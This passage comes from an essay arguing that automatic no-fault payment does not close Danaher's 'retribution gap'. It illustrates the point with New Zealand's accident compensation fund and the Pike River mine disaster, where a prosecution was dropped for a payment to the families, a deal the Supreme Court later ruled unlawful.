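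Automatic payment does nothing to close Danaher's retribution gap either. In New Zealand, which has the longest experience of such a scheme, a public fund has paid people injured in accidents regardless of fault since 1974, and they generally cannot sue for compensation. Blame has moved to professional discipline and prosecutions under safety law.

In 2010 an explosion at the Pike River coal mine killed 29 men, and the fund supported their families. The safety regulator charged the mine's former chief executive, Peter Whittall, but dropped the case in 2013 after his lawyers offered a payment of NZ$3.41 million to the families and the two survivors. Two of the bereaved, Anna Osborne and Sonya Rockhouse, challenged the deal in court. In 2017 the Supreme Court ruled that the deal had been an unlawful bargain to drop a prosecution in return for money, but the ruling did not revive the charges.
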